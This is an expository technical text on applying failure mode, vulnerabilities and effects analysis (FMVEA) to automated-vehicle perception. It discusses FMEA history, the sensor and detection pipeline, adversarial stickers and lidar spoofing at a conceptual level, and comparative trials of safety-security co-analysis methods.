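# Failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) for vehicle perception

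## FMEA, vehicle perception and adversarial inputs

Failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis (FMVEA) is an engineering method for listing, component by component, how a system can fail, how someone could attack it, and what would happen in either case. It appeared in 2014 as an extension of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a much older method that covers only failures. Engineers can apply FMVEA to an automated vehicle's perception system, the sensors and software that work out what is on the road ahead. Perception is hard to analyze this way because someone can mislead it from outside the car, with an object or a light signal, without damaging a part or gaining access to a computer.

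Suppose a car with a front camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, is approaching a vehicle stopped in its lane. The car brakes if its perception system reports the vehicle in time, and may hit it otherwise. A broken camera, a low sun or a deliberate attempt to deceive the system could make it miss the vehicle or report it too late.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

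The US military developed FMEA in the 1940s and documented the procedure in 1949 as MIL-P-1629, according to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), from the Pentagon-sponsored Reliability Analysis Center, instead credits NASA, which did not exist until 1958. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, notes that Ford has been credited with creating the method in 1977, although Ford and Toyota were both using it before then. The military origin is the safest reading, given the 1949 document. Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, also begin with the military in 1949, followed by Ford's adaptation for cars and a consolidated version from the Automotive Industry Action Group in 1993.

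The method works from the bottom up. Analysts take one component at a time, work out how it could fail, and trace the effects through to the whole product. Fault tree analysis, which usually accompanies it, starts from an unwanted event, such as a collision, and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), the revision known as MIL-STD-1629A. A failure cause is the defect or physical process behind a failure, and a failure mode is how the failure shows itself. In the Reliability Analysis Center's transistor example, a crack in the silicon is the underlying mechanism and an open circuit between two terminals is the failure mode. A failure can have a local effect on the component itself, an effect on the next level up, and an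 end effect on the complete system. For a car, the end effect is what the vehicle does on the road, also called the vehicle-level effect. If a solder joint in the front camera cracks (the cause), the camera delivers no image (the mode), the detection software receives no input, and the car may brake late.

This chain repeats at every level. The missing image is a failure mode of the camera and a failure cause for the detection software one level up. Analysts therefore have to choose the level at which their rows begin, and two competent teams can describe the same event in different rows.

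VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association, divides the work into seven steps. The team fixes the scope, breaks the system into elements, assigns functions to them, links the possible malfunctions into a network, rates the risks, decides on measures with names and deadlines, and documents the result. The table normally has columns for function, failure mode, effect, cause, severity, occurrence, detection and risk priority number (RPN), as Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018), in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering*, set out. Severity, occurrence and detection are ratings, usually from 1 to 10. A high detection rating means that the failure is hard to notice. The RPN is the product of the three:

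RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

With illustrative ratings, two rows for the front camera might look like this (the function column is left out):

| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Vehicle-level effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera | No image | Cracked solder joint | Late braking for a stopped vehicle | 9 | 3 | 2 | 54 |
| Front camera | Blurred image | Haze on the lens | Late braking for a stopped vehicle | 9 | 4 | 7 | 252 |

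Haze scores far worse, mainly because the camera keeps delivering images and no fault is reported. A monitor that checks image sharpness might lower the detection rating from 7 to 3 and the RPN to 108. Severity stays at 9 because a collision would be just as bad.

The risk priority number (RPN) is useful for little besides sorting rows. A deadly but rare failure (10 × 2 × 3) and a frequent nuisance (3 × 10 × 2) both score 60. In 2019 the American and German industry associations replaced the RPN with an action priority rating in their joint handbook, though the German association, VDA, still mentioned the RPN in 2025 as an output of FMEA.

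The method's treatment of combined failures matters a good deal for perception. The Department of Defense tells analysts to trace the effects of each failure as if it were the only one in the system. This keeps the table manageable, because 100 failure modes need only 100 rows, while their possible pairs would need 4,950. However, if a first failure would go unnoticed, analysts must also consider the effects of a second, and they must identify multiple failures that could end in catastrophe. The method therefore allows for combinations but relies on someone to think of them.

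The other is software, which the 1980 procedures exclude. Engineers have since extended FMEA to software by analysing functions and logical errors instead of broken parts. VDA recommends this but warns that an FMEA covers only the states its team knew about and modelled, which is a serious limitation for software with complex state changes and emergent behaviour.

### From light and laser returns to tracked objects

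An automated vehicle's perception pipeline is the series of steps that turns sensor readings into a description of the road. Each step passes on less data than it takes in.

| Step | Takes in | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the scene | A grid of pixel values, many times a second |
| Lidar | Reflections of its own laser pulses | A point cloud, meaning a set of positions in three dimensions |
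| Detection | Pixels or point clouds | Boxes around objects, each with a class and a confidence score |
| Fusion | Boxes from the camera and the lidar | One list of objects |
| Tracking | Object lists from successive moments | Objects with a position, speed and direction |
| World model | Tracked objects and the course of the lane | The description from which the planner chooses a manoeuvre |

A camera records colour and brightness in fine detail, but a single image does not directly measure distance. A lidar calculates distance as *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between sending a pulse and receiving its reflection. The reflection from a vehicle 60 metres away arrives after 0.4 microseconds. The lidar sends pulses in many directions, and the measured points are farther apart at longer range. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, their points are about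 21 centimetres apart at 60 metres, and one sweep across the back of a car 1.8 metres wide yields eight or nine points. At 120 metres it yields about four.

Detection usually relies on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings. A training procedure adjusts these settings until the network gives the right answers on labelled examples. Given an image of the stopped vehicle, the network might return a box, the label "car" and a score of 0.9. The software then discards every box whose score is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the vehicle stays in the output when its score drops to 0.6 but is removed when it drops to 0.4. A second network detects objects in the point cloud in the same way.

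Fusion converts the two sets of boxes to one system of coordinates and matches those that belong to the same object. The camera contributes a reliable class and the lidar a reliable distance. When only one of them reports an object, the designers' fusion rule settles whether the object stays on the list. (Some designs combine the sensor data earlier, inside a single network, and then there are no separate camera and lidar detections to compare.)

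Tracking links the objects in one list to those in the next. It estimates speed from the change in position, which is how the car determines that the vehicle ahead is standing still. Trackers commonly confirm an object only after several detections and delete it only after several misses. Missing a single frame therefore tends to do no harm, but missing several in a row does. At 90 kilometres an hour and ten updates a second, the car travels 2.5 metres between updates.

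Whether a stopped vehicle matters also depends on where the lane runs. Bagschik and colleagues modelled a driverless vehicle that shields road works on the hard shoulder of a motorway. In their model, selecting the relevant object depends on perceiving both the object and the edges of the hard shoulder. The planner receives a world model rather than pixels or laser points, so if the stopped vehicle is missing from that model, the planner will not brake for it.

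### Adversarial inputs

A neural network can give a wrong answer to an input that differs very little from one it handles correctly. When somebody has made the input for that purpose, researchers call it an adversarial example. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, define it mathematically. Take an original input *x*₀ whose correct label is *y*₀. The attacker looks for a change Δ, no larger than a small limit ε, after which the network *f* no longer returns the correct label:

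*f*(*x*₀ + Δ) ≠ *y*₀, where ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the network return one particular wrong label. Adversarial inputs can exist because an image consists of hundreds of thousands of values or more and the network's score depends on all of them together, so changes too small to notice in any one place can add up to a large change in the score. Training makes the network accurate on images like those in the training set but guarantees little about its accuracy on others.

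The definition suits an attacker who can alter the image data directly. Somebody at the roadside cannot, and Yan and Yin tabulate roughly fifty classical methods but mark only two as physical attacks. A wider definition is more useful for vehicles, in which an adversarial input is a physical object, marking or signal that someone has made to cause an error in a perception system that is otherwise working as built. It may be in plain view, such as a sticker on the back of a van that a human driver would see but not find unusual.

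If such a sticker on the stopped vehicle pushes the detector's score below the threshold, the detector misses the vehicle even though the camera recorded the sticker accurately and the computer ran the network's calculations correctly. The error occurs because the relation the network learned in training between pixels and the class "car" does not hold for this pattern.

A lidar is vulnerable in the measurement itself because its receiver has a limited ability to distinguish its own reflections from light sent by another source. A false return from such a source, called a spoofed return, adds a point to the point cloud where there is no surface. Enough false points can lead the detector to report a nonexistent object. Interference can also hide a real object.

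Neither case involves an intrusion. In a conventional cyberattack, an attacker changes code, forges messages or steals keys inside the vehicle's electronics, and engineers can defend against that with encryption and access control. Those defences don't stop a sticker, because the vehicle's sensors pick it up like anything else on the road. According to Yan and Yin, the threat arises when a finished network is in use, and the tasks at risk include vehicle detection, traffic sign recognition, lidar perception and lane segmentation. They also describe transfer attacks, in which an input made against one network succeeds against another, so a second network may be a weaker backup than it appears.

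The Department of Defense's version of FMEA included a separate task, damage mode and effects analysis, for working out what hostile weapons would do to a system and whether the system could still complete its mission. That analysis starts from damage, so it would not cover an adversarial sticker, which leaves every component of the car intact.

### One missed vehicle, three causes

Suppose the camera detector fails to report the stopped vehicle and the car brakes too late. A solder joint may have cracked, so that no image arrived. This is a random hardware failure, because the part used to work and replacing it fixes the fault. Engineers can often assign such a failure a rate. The Reliability Analysis Center gives the example of a transistor with 0.12345 failures per million hours. Open circuits account for 9 per cent of these failures, or about 0.011 per million hours.

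A working camera can also lose the outline of the vehicle in the glare of a low sun. This is a performance limitation, meaning that the system has no fault but handles the conditions badly, and a new camera of the same type would do no better. How often it happens depends on the weather, the road and the time of day. Bagschik and colleagues point out that ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, defines a hazard by malfunctioning behaviour. They added scenes in which their vehicle has no malfunction but operates outside its intended limits. A separate standard, ISO 21448, now covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

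Somebody may also have put a marking on the stopped vehicle to keep the detector from reporting it. No part has failed in this case either, but a person chose the conditions. The weakness in the network may even be the same one. A pattern that a sign painter happened to put on a trailer exposes a performance limitation, but it is an attack if someone put it there to make cars crash. The estimate of how often it will occur changes, because engineers can count hours of low sun, whereas an attacker who has found a pattern that works can use it at any time. Nigam and colleagues make the related point that the occurrence rating in an FMEA reflects the likelihood of faults, not attacks.

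Carmakers analyse malfunctions and attacks separately before they analyse individual components. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), under ISO 26262, they consider what malfunctions could do in traffic. They rate each hazard by severity, exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it, and derive safety goals from the result. In a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), under the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, they identify what needs protection, who could attack it and how easily, and what the consequences would be. VDA wants carmakers to coordinate the two analyses and add any hazard found only in the TARA to the HARA.

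A HARA requires no detailed design, so it cannot show which component would fail. FMEA can, and FMVEA adds attacks to the same table. In the table for this car, the row for a camera detector that misses the stopped vehicle would list the lidar as the safeguard, and the row for the lidar detector would list the camera. Both entries are correct unless both detectors miss the same object.

An FMVEA table has one row for each component and mode, but an adversarial input acts through several components in succession or at the same time. Even if a sticker affects only the camera detector, the detector's row is not enough to determine the outcome. The car may still brake, depending on the fusion rule, how many misses the tracker allows before it deletes an object, and how many metres remain. The central question about using FMVEA on perception is whether a table of this form can capture adversarial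 inputs.

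## The FMVEA procedure and trials of it

To list attacks and failures in the same table, analysts have to record why each one happened, how it showed itself and what followed. In 2014, Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues at the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Vienna University of Technology proposed a way of doing this in *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. They had networked industrial equipment in mind, for which the basic safety standard, IEC 61508, contained only a few security requirements. Most security standards dealt with business computing. They worried that safety analysts would overlook security weaknesses that could cause an accident.

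### Two chains of cause and effect

They started from FMEA's chain of cause, mode and effect and built a matching one for attacks. The attack chain has an extra link, the threat agent, because a weakness does nothing until somebody exploits it. For the car approaching a stopped vehicle, the two chains might look like this:

| Failure | Example | Attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure cause | Weak solder joint in the front camera | Vulnerability | Camera detector loses confidence when a certain pattern is in view |
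| Random event | Vibration breaks the joint | Threat agent | Someone who sticks the pattern on the stopped vehicle |
| Failure mode | Camera delivers no image | Threat mode | Loss of integrity in the detector's output |
| Failure effect | No camera detection, late braking | Threat effect | No camera detection, late braking |

The last row is the same on both sides, which is the main argument for a combined table. A team that has already worked out what happens when the camera detector misses a vehicle does not need to repeat the analysis for an attack that causes the same miss.

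Schmittner and colleagues sort vulnerabilities into hardware, software and network weaknesses, following the information security standard ISO/IEC 27005. One of their hardware examples is a microcontroller that outsiders can still reprogram, perhaps because someone skipped a commissioning step. A detector's sensitivity to a pattern fits this scheme poorly. The detector's neural network is software, so the sensitivity could be called a software weakness, but there is no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct.

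The threat agents in the analysis are hackers, computer criminals, terrorists, industrial spies and insiders, each with typical aims and means. For example, a hacker may want status and has limited resources, while an insider may want revenge, knows the system and has easy access to it. The analysis leaves viruses and other agents that act without human control for later work. It treats the risk from a vulnerability as negligible if there is no threat agent. This doesn't suit perception well, because a harmful pattern can also occur by accident, so the same weakness needs a failure row as well as a threat row.

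The threat mode is the way in which security fails. The initial list of threat modes comes from STRIDE (spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege), a Microsoft classification. Each category violates a security attribute. For example, tampering violates integrity, and denial of service violates availability.

The threat effect is the consequence for the system's operation. It is described in terms of dependability (reliability, availability, maintainability and safety) rather than security. Which of these attributes suffers depends on the system, its surroundings and what it is doing at the time. For example, a loss of integrity in a car's camera detector may cause a crash at 90 kilometres an hour but has no consequence for safety when the car is parked.

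### The order of the work

Chockalingam, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods*, a survey of seven such methods, break FMVEA into eight steps:

1. Analyse the functions of the system to obtain a list of components.
2. Select a component.
3. Identify its failure modes and threat modes.
4. Identify the effect of each mode.
5. Rate the severity of that effect.
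6. Identify the failure causes, or the vulnerabilities and threat agents.
7. Estimate the probability of the failure or attack.
8. Multiply severity by probability to obtain a risk number.

The team then returns to step 2 with another component. In the 2014 flow chart, analysts consider failure modes and threat modes separately but consider their effects and causes together, because a security breach can lead to a safety problem and vice versa.

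The team identifies causes late in this order, after rating severity. Schmittner and colleagues intended this. With a generic list of threat modes, a team can anticipate a threat, assess its effects, and only then search for weaknesses that would make it possible. This is probably the method's most useful feature for perception. An analyst can write down "camera detector misses a stopped vehicle" and rate the result as severe even if nobody has published an attack that achieves it. When somebody publishes one, the team adds a cause to the existing row.

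Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević see a similar advantage in *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, a review of 33 publications selected from more than 13,000 search results. They note that a team using FMVEA can keep its earlier results and redo the analysis when a new threat or vulnerability is discovered. This is possible because the analysis is based on a model of the system, but it also means that the results depend on the quality of that model. For example, if the model omits the path from the tracker back to the detector, the analysis will have no row for it.

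### The engine test stand

To demonstrate the method, Schmittner and colleagues analysed an engine test stand in an industrial plant. The stand has one or more measurement devices, which staff configure for each type of engine through a local operator panel. A remote back-end system can query a device's condition over a public mobile phone network (GSM) to plan maintenance. Measurements and configuration data are supposed to stay local.

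The functional analysis starts with a mission statement, "Dependable measurements of different systems", and produces three documents. A functional tree divides the mission into functions, such as performing a measurement or storing a configuration. A function/device matrix then assigns each function to a piece of equipment. Of the thirteen functions in the example, nine belong to the measurement device, three to the operator panel and one to the back-end system. Finally, a connection matrix marks which devices communicate. The measurement device is linked to both of the others, which are not linked to each other.

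These documents make it fairly clear where to begin. The measurement device has the most functions and takes part in every connection, and Schmittner and colleagues analyse it first. They go to the STRIDE list, take spoofing, and ask what it would mean for this device. The answer is that an attacker poses as the measurement device when communicating with the others. That is the threat mode in all four rows of their published table:

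| Row | Vulnerability | System status | Threat effect | System effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No check of the device's identity; attacker can physically reach the device or its connection | Normal operation | Attacker sends false measurements | Unreliable system | Critical |
| 2 | GSM link, which a fake base station can intercept | Remote query of device status | Attacker sends false data on the device's condition | Unavailable system, because of needless maintenance | Marginal |
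| 3 | GSM link, as in row 2 | Remote query of device status | Attacker captures login credentials | Damage to system integrity | Insignificant |
| 4 | No check of the device's identity, as in row 1 | Configuration change | Attacker intercepts the new configuration | Unreliable and potentially unsafe system | Catastrophic |

Further columns give likelihood scores for each attack by an insider and by a hacker. In their commentary on the table, Schmittner and colleagues number the vulnerabilities differently, assigning the GSM weakness to rows 1 and 2 and physical access to rows 3 and 4. The table must be correct, because the false measurements in row 1 go to the local operator panel, which has no GSM link, and the credentials in row 3 are those the back-end system sends when it logs in remotely.

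In row 1, the attacker inserts equipment between the device and the panel, or records messages and replays them. Engines that should fail the test may then pass, and good engines may fail. The plant then produces more rejects or becomes liable for defective products.

In row 2 the attacker sets up a fake base station that carries all traffic between the back-end system and the device. If the attacker reports the device as worse than it is, the plant stops production for needless maintenance. If the attacker reports it as better than it is, a defect may remain undetected. The "marginal" rating covers only the needless maintenance. A defective measurement device can presumably give wrong measurements, which row 1 rates as critical, so row 2 contains two effects and should be two rows. An analysis of perception can easily combine two effects in the same way. "Detector reports the wrong position"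 might mean that a vehicle appears farther away than it is, so the car brakes too late, or that it appears closer, so the car brakes too early.

Row 3 has the lowest rating because the severity scale counts only consequences for dependability, which stolen credentials do not immediately harm. However, the attacker can later use the credentials to get into the measurement device.

Row 4 ranks highest. In it, the attacker intercepts a configuration change and confirms it to the panel as if the device had accepted it. Where several devices serve one test stand, they may then be using different settings. The stand can tilt the engine to test its lubrication in curves, and if one device runs a different measuring cycle at that moment, the engine and the stand could be destroyed.

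All four rows describe the same deception of the same device, yet the severity ranges from insignificant to catastrophic. Much of the difference comes from what the system was doing at the time, which the table records in a system status column. An ordinary FMEA table, like the one for the front camera, has no such column. An analysis of a car needs one because a detector that misses a stopped vehicle for half a second may do no harm at 150 metres but may leave too little room to brake at 40 metres.

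The example is weak evidence for the method. The published table is an excerpt that covers one STRIDE category for one of three devices. It contains no failure rows, so it does not show the combination of safety and security that the method was designed for. The columns also depart slightly from the definitions. Schmittner and colleagues define the threat effect as the system quality that suffers, but the table lists that quality under "system effect" and uses the threat effect column for what the attacker does. The table's usage is more practical, and for a car it corresponds to the distinction between local and vehicle-level effects.

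### Single causes and early designs

Schmittner and colleagues acknowledge FMVEA's main weakness, which is that it inherits FMEA's restriction to single causes, so analysts could overlook some multi-stage attacks. They expect this to be a particular problem where an attacker has to compromise several systems to reach its target. Lisova and colleagues list the same restriction in their review.

Row 3 of the test stand has a severity of "insignificant", although the captured credentials are useful to an attacker mainly as preparation for something worse. That worse event would need its own row, with "attacker holds valid credentials" as its cause, but the procedure doesn't require anyone to write one. The Department of Defense has a rule about first failures that would go unnoticed. FMVEA has no equivalent rule for attacks, even though credential theft tends to go unnoticed.

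Suppose an attacker puts a sticker on the stopped vehicle and also aims a laser at the car's lidar from the roadside. The analyst fills in each row assuming that the other sensor works, so the vehicle-level effect in both may be "none" or "slightly late braking", and the collision appears in neither. Schmittner and colleagues suggest that combining fault trees and attack trees, which are diagrams of how several events lead to one outcome, could make up for this omission.

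The other limit is timing. They consider FMVEA, like FMEA of software, best suited to a qualitative, high-level analysis in the early phases of design. At that stage a team can still change the architecture easily, for example by choosing a different fusion rule. However, engineers cannot test a perception network until they have trained it, and its response to particular patterns can change every time they retrain it. In an early FMVEA, the team can record that the camera detector may be sensitive to adversarial patterns, but they need to test the finished network to find out whether it is, and how badly, and then revise the rows.

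### Trials on vehicles, a boat and a platoon

Analysts have since tried the method on other systems. None of the trials described here included a perception neural network in the table, so they provide evidence about how much work the procedure takes and what kinds of hazard it identifies, but only indirect evidence about detectors and fusion.

Schmittner and other co-authors first applied FMVEA to road vehicles in the same year as the test stand, examining possible attacks and failures in intelligent and cooperative vehicles, which exchange information with others. According to Chockalingam and colleagues, they analysed a telematics control unit, which connects a car to outside networks. Chockalingam and colleagues also record an application to radio-based train control. Silva and Lopes had used an analysis under the same name even earlier, on a railway project. Lisova and colleagues describe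 this 2013 work, in which the pair were preparing a safety-critical railway system for certification and derived possible security failures for every safety failure they had identified. More recently, Bolbot and colleagues used an adapted version of FMVEA to study cyberattacks on the dual-fuel engine of an inland waterway ship.

All of these trials involve equipment with communication links or conventional control software, which STRIDE suits well. They show that engineers in several industries can fill in the FMVEA table, but judging how good the table is requires comparing it with something else.

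#### The comparison with CHASSIS

Schmittner, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A Case Study of FMVEA and CHASSIS as Safety and Security Co-Analysis*, made the first such comparison, on a system that sends updates to cars over the air. CHASSIS (Combined Harm Assessment of Safety and Security for Information Systems) starts from use cases, which describe what people do with a system. Experts turn these into misuse cases by using guide words to think of what could go wrong. They then draw sequence diagrams that show how a failure or an attack would unfold message by message, and derive safety and security requirements from the diagrams.

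Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, conclude that CHASSIS can be used at the concept stage, when little about the system is settled, whereas FMVEA needs at least a list of elements and the connections between them. CHASSIS also lets analysts consider risks that do not arise directly from the system model. However, it depends heavily on who takes part, and a new group of experts may bring viewpoints that change the results.

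The system model is important for adversarial inputs such as the sticker on the stopped vehicle, which is not an element of the car and has no entry in a connection matrix. A CHASSIS team might well propose the sticker, since "a person tampers with an object on the road" is a natural misuse case, but an FMVEA team will consider it only if they treat the light entering the camera as a connection.

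#### The autonomous boat

Torkildson and colleagues, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology and the ship classification company DNV GL, added a third method and measured the effort. They studied ReVolt, a three-metre, 1:20 scale model of a planned autonomous cargo ship. At the time, the model was operated remotely and still lacked the sensors and functions for tracking other objects.

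The third method was System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with its security extension, STPA-Sec. It works from the top down. Analysts first decide which losses are unacceptable, such as a collision, and draw the system as a structure of controllers and the things they control. For each control action, such as changing the boat's speed, they consider when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, or to give it too early, too late or in the wrong amount. They then look for causes, which may be faults or attacks.

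The recorded hours add up as follows:

| Method | Starts from | Hours | A hazard it brought out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | Components | 55 | Loss of the communication link |
| CHASSIS | Use cases | 82.5 | Operator acts before completing the safety procedures, and delayed feedback makes the boat execute commands too late |
| STPA with STPA-Sec | Losses and control actions | 105 | Operator sets a route and launch position while the dock has not given permission because other ships are leaving |

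These figures make FMVEA look somewhat faster than a like-for-like comparison would. The STPA total includes 23 hours spent identifying countermeasures, an activity not listed for FMVEA. Torkildson and colleagues also concentrated the FMVEA on the boat's embedded computer, because all other components connect to it, while the STPA covered control of the boat's position, speed, course and access. However, they carried out the FMVEA first, when they presumably knew the boat least well, which may have slowed it. They say only that the other two methods can be more time-consuming, which seems about right.

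The difference in what they found is more informative than the difference in hours. With FMVEA they mostly identified failures of single components, such as a lost connection or a failed update, and attacks on them, such as jamming the wireless link. They found hazards that arise between components, or between the boat and its operators, mainly with STPA, and hazards that depend on the order of operations mainly with CHASSIS. An operator can choose a route that the dock has not cleared without any component failing, so an analyst who goes through the components one at a time has no particular reason to think of it.

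A missed vehicle ahead can be a hazard of this kind, resulting from failures that would each look minor in their own rows. The camera detector may report a score just below its threshold, the lidar detector may place its box slightly too far to one side for fusion to match it, and the tracker may delete the object one update later.

They suggest using STPA or CHASSIS to identify hazards and FMVEA to rate some of them, because FMVEA is the only one of the three designed for rating. This would suit perception quite well. The team would first establish what the car must not do and under which conditions, and then use the FMVEA table to record which components' errors could cause it.

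#### The platoon

Cioroaica, Kar and Sorokos reached a similar view of the method's strengths and weaknesses in *Comparison of Safety and Security analysis techniques*. Cioroaica and Sorokos work at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, and Kar at Magna, a car parts maker. Their example is a platoon, a line of vehicles that drive close together at the same speed to save fuel. A roadside unit sends a speed limit to the leading vehicle, which radios it to the others, so a single compromised vehicle can endanger the whole platoon.

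FMVEA was the least demanding method in a comparison with CHASSIS, STPA-Sec and SAHARA (Security-Aware Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment), which combines the car industry's hazard analysis (HARA) with STRIDE. FMVEA requires only a diagram of the physical parts, is easy to follow for anyone who knows FMEA, and yields a ranking of risks. However, it does not explicitly address functions of the system as a whole, so a team may list exploitable vulnerabilities for every component and still miss critical threats to the overall system.

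Cioroaica and colleagues did not measure effort themselves but relied on the boat study, so the two studies provide only one set of figures. They also state that FMVEA requires no expertise in the field of application. This is plausible for a platoon, where STRIDE's standard questions about messages and identities cover much of the problem, but much less plausible for a camera detector. Someone who has never worked with neural networks is unlikely to know that a printed pattern can suppress a detection, or that a second network may have the same weakness.

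Researchers disagree about when FMVEA can begin. Cioroaica and colleagues think it can start earlier than CHASSIS because it needs so little documentation. Torkildson and colleagues think it may be unusable early in a project because it needs a component list, and there may be no design yet. Both can be right, depending on whether a project settles its hardware or its use cases first. An automated car usually has a provisional set of sensors from the start, though its fusion and tracking software may change many times.

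Both groups of researchers expect different teams to arrive at comparable FMVEA results, which would help anyone checking another team's table, but neither tested this by giving the same system to two teams. Torkildson and colleagues consider STPA about as repeatable as FMVEA, while Cioroaica and colleagues consider it among the least repeatable methods. The test stand gives some reason to doubt that FMVEA results would be comparable. Schmittner and colleagues entered the false measurements of row 1 under spoofing because the attacker poses as the device, but another team could reasonably have called them tampering because the data are false. The difference in labels is harmless unless each team assumes that the other category has nothing to add, in which case they may search for different vulnerabilities.

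#### How safety and security measures affect each other

A measure that improves security can make safety worse. Lisova and colleagues give the example of encryption, which protects a message but delays it, possibly beyond the time that safety allows. Encrypting the link between a car's camera and its computer might remove one threat row but worsen a failure in another row, the late arrival of images. Torkildson and colleagues warn that analysts may overlook such interactions in FMVEA because they can complete the safety and security rows independently.

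Armato, Khatun and Fischer (2026), in *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework*, make the same criticism in other terms. They work at Bosch, and they object that FMVEA leaves the interdependencies between failures and attacks to qualitative mapping or expert judgement. In their own method, analysts give each influence of a measure on the other domain a factor *C* between −1 (harmful) and 1 (helpful). They then use the factors to correct the occurrence rating *O* from the ordinary FMEA table:

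*O*corrected = *O* − *O* × (sum of the factors *C*), rounded down and kept between 1 and 10

The same correction applies to the detection rating. If a failure has an occurrence rating of 6 and a security measure helps to prevent it with a factor of 0.3, the corrected rating is 6 − (0.3 × 6) = 4.2, rounded down to 4. With a factor of −0.3, the measure would raise the rating to 7.8, rounded down to 7.

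The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on where the factors come from. Armato and colleagues tried their method on a register in a sensor chip that stores calibration values. They can examine this circuit directly to determine how much of the logic that carries a fault to the output is also under an attacker's control. This seems hard to do for a camera detector. An attacker with a sticker controls part of the image, and nearly all of the network's calculations depend on the image, so the overlap would be nearly complete for any pattern, whether or not it had an effect.

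The boat study is the only one of these comparisons to address learning systems directly. Torkildson and colleagues expect that none of their three methods will be sufficient for highly intelligent autonomous systems that can learn, because such systems are harder to review. They think STPA and CHASSIS may do better than FMVEA there, since what the vessel has to do remains the same however engineers implement it, and they call for continuous verification as the system learns. These are judgements rather than findings, as their boat could not yet track other objects or learn to do so. FMVEA is difficult to apply to learning systems because it begins with a list of components and the ways each can go wrong, and that list is much harder to write for a trained network than for a measurement device.

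## Dividing a perception system into components and failure modes

A team begins an FMVEA by deciding which components to list. For the car approaching a stopped vehicle, the list could have a single entry called "perception", or hundreds of entries, down to the layers of a neural network. This choice largely determines which failures the team will notice, because each row of the analysis describes something that one listed component does wrong.

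### The example car

The car has a front camera, a lidar, a detector for each, a fusion step, a tracker and a planner. Its mission statement could be "Report every object in the lane in time to stop". Following the procedure that Schmittner and colleagues used for the engine test stand, the team divides this mission into functions and assigns each one to a component:

| Function | Camera | Lidar | Camera detector | Lidar detector | Fusion | Tracker | Planner |
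|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record light from the scene | X | | | | | | |
| Measure distances | | X | | | | | |
| Find objects in images | | | X | | | | |
| Find objects in point clouds | | | | X | | | |
| Combine the two sets of boxes | | | | | X | | |
| Estimate speed | | | | | | X | |
| Decide whether an object exists | | | X | X | X | X | |
| Choose when to brake | | | | | | | X |

Each function on the test stand belonged to exactly one device, but in the perception system both detectors, fusion and the tracker jointly determine whether an object exists. A failure of this function therefore doesn't fit in a single row of the FMVEA table.

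The columns also differ from those of the test stand, which were physical devices. One computer may run both detectors, fusion, the tracker and the planner, so a matrix of devices would merge all five into one column. The computer still needs its own rows, since a power failure would stop all five at once.

The connection matrix also has a row for the scene, which is not part of the car, because everything the sensors measure comes from it:

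| From / to | Camera | Lidar | Camera detector | Lidar detector | Fusion | Tracker | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | X | X | | | | | |
| Camera | | | X | | | | |
| Lidar | | | | X | | | |
| Camera detector | | | | | X | | |
| Lidar detector | | | | | X | | |
| Fusion | | | | | | X | |
| Tracker | | | | | | | X |

The camera and lidar detectors both feed into fusion, so if the camera detector misses the stopped vehicle, the lidar detector may still report it. The only path from fusion to the planner goes through the tracker, and no other component can restore the vehicle if the tracker deletes it.

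### Coarse and fine division

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, divide a driver assistance system fairly coarsely into five levels, from the complete service (such as adaptive cruise control) down to the individual sensor. They analyse functions such as "distance to the vehicle ahead" without examining the algorithm behind them. Carmakers could share an analysis of this kind. Molloy and McDermid compare this to practice in civil aviation, where engineers keep lists of known hazards for standard equipment and extend them for new designs. For example, the Airbus A380's actively steered landing gear adds the hazard of landing with the wheels out of line.

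The drawback is that a reader learns that a wrong distance is dangerous but not what to repair, because almost every row of their table for radar-based cruise control lists the same three causes: a malfunctioning radar, incorrect interpretation of its data, and a value out of range. A single "perception" component in the example car would also hide the two separate paths to fusion.

In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), Ceccarelli and Secci divided a vehicle camera much more finely, into five parts for their FMEA: the lens, the body, the colour filter, the image sensor and the image signal processor, which turns raw sensor readings into a finished picture. They describe 26 kinds of failure. At the camera's output, these reduce to two failure modes, "no image" and "altered image", and a table that treats the camera as one component might list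 only these two.

They applied 130 versions of the failures to street photographs and ran six published detectors on the results to find out how much the kind of alteration matters. They scored each detector by average precision, a percentage that falls when the detector misses cars or reports cars that are not there. On clean images, the scores for boxes drawn in the image were between 86 and 90 per cent. Dirt on the lens made little difference on average, and 500 dead pixels lowered no detector's score by more than about four points. Colour fringes that the image processor had failed to remove were far worse, though an analyst judging by eye might well have considered the dirt more serious. The mildest fringes reduced the scores to between 23 and 80 per cent, and the most severe to between 1 and 38 per cent. The highest of these figures belong to detectors that use two cameras, only one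 of which had failed.

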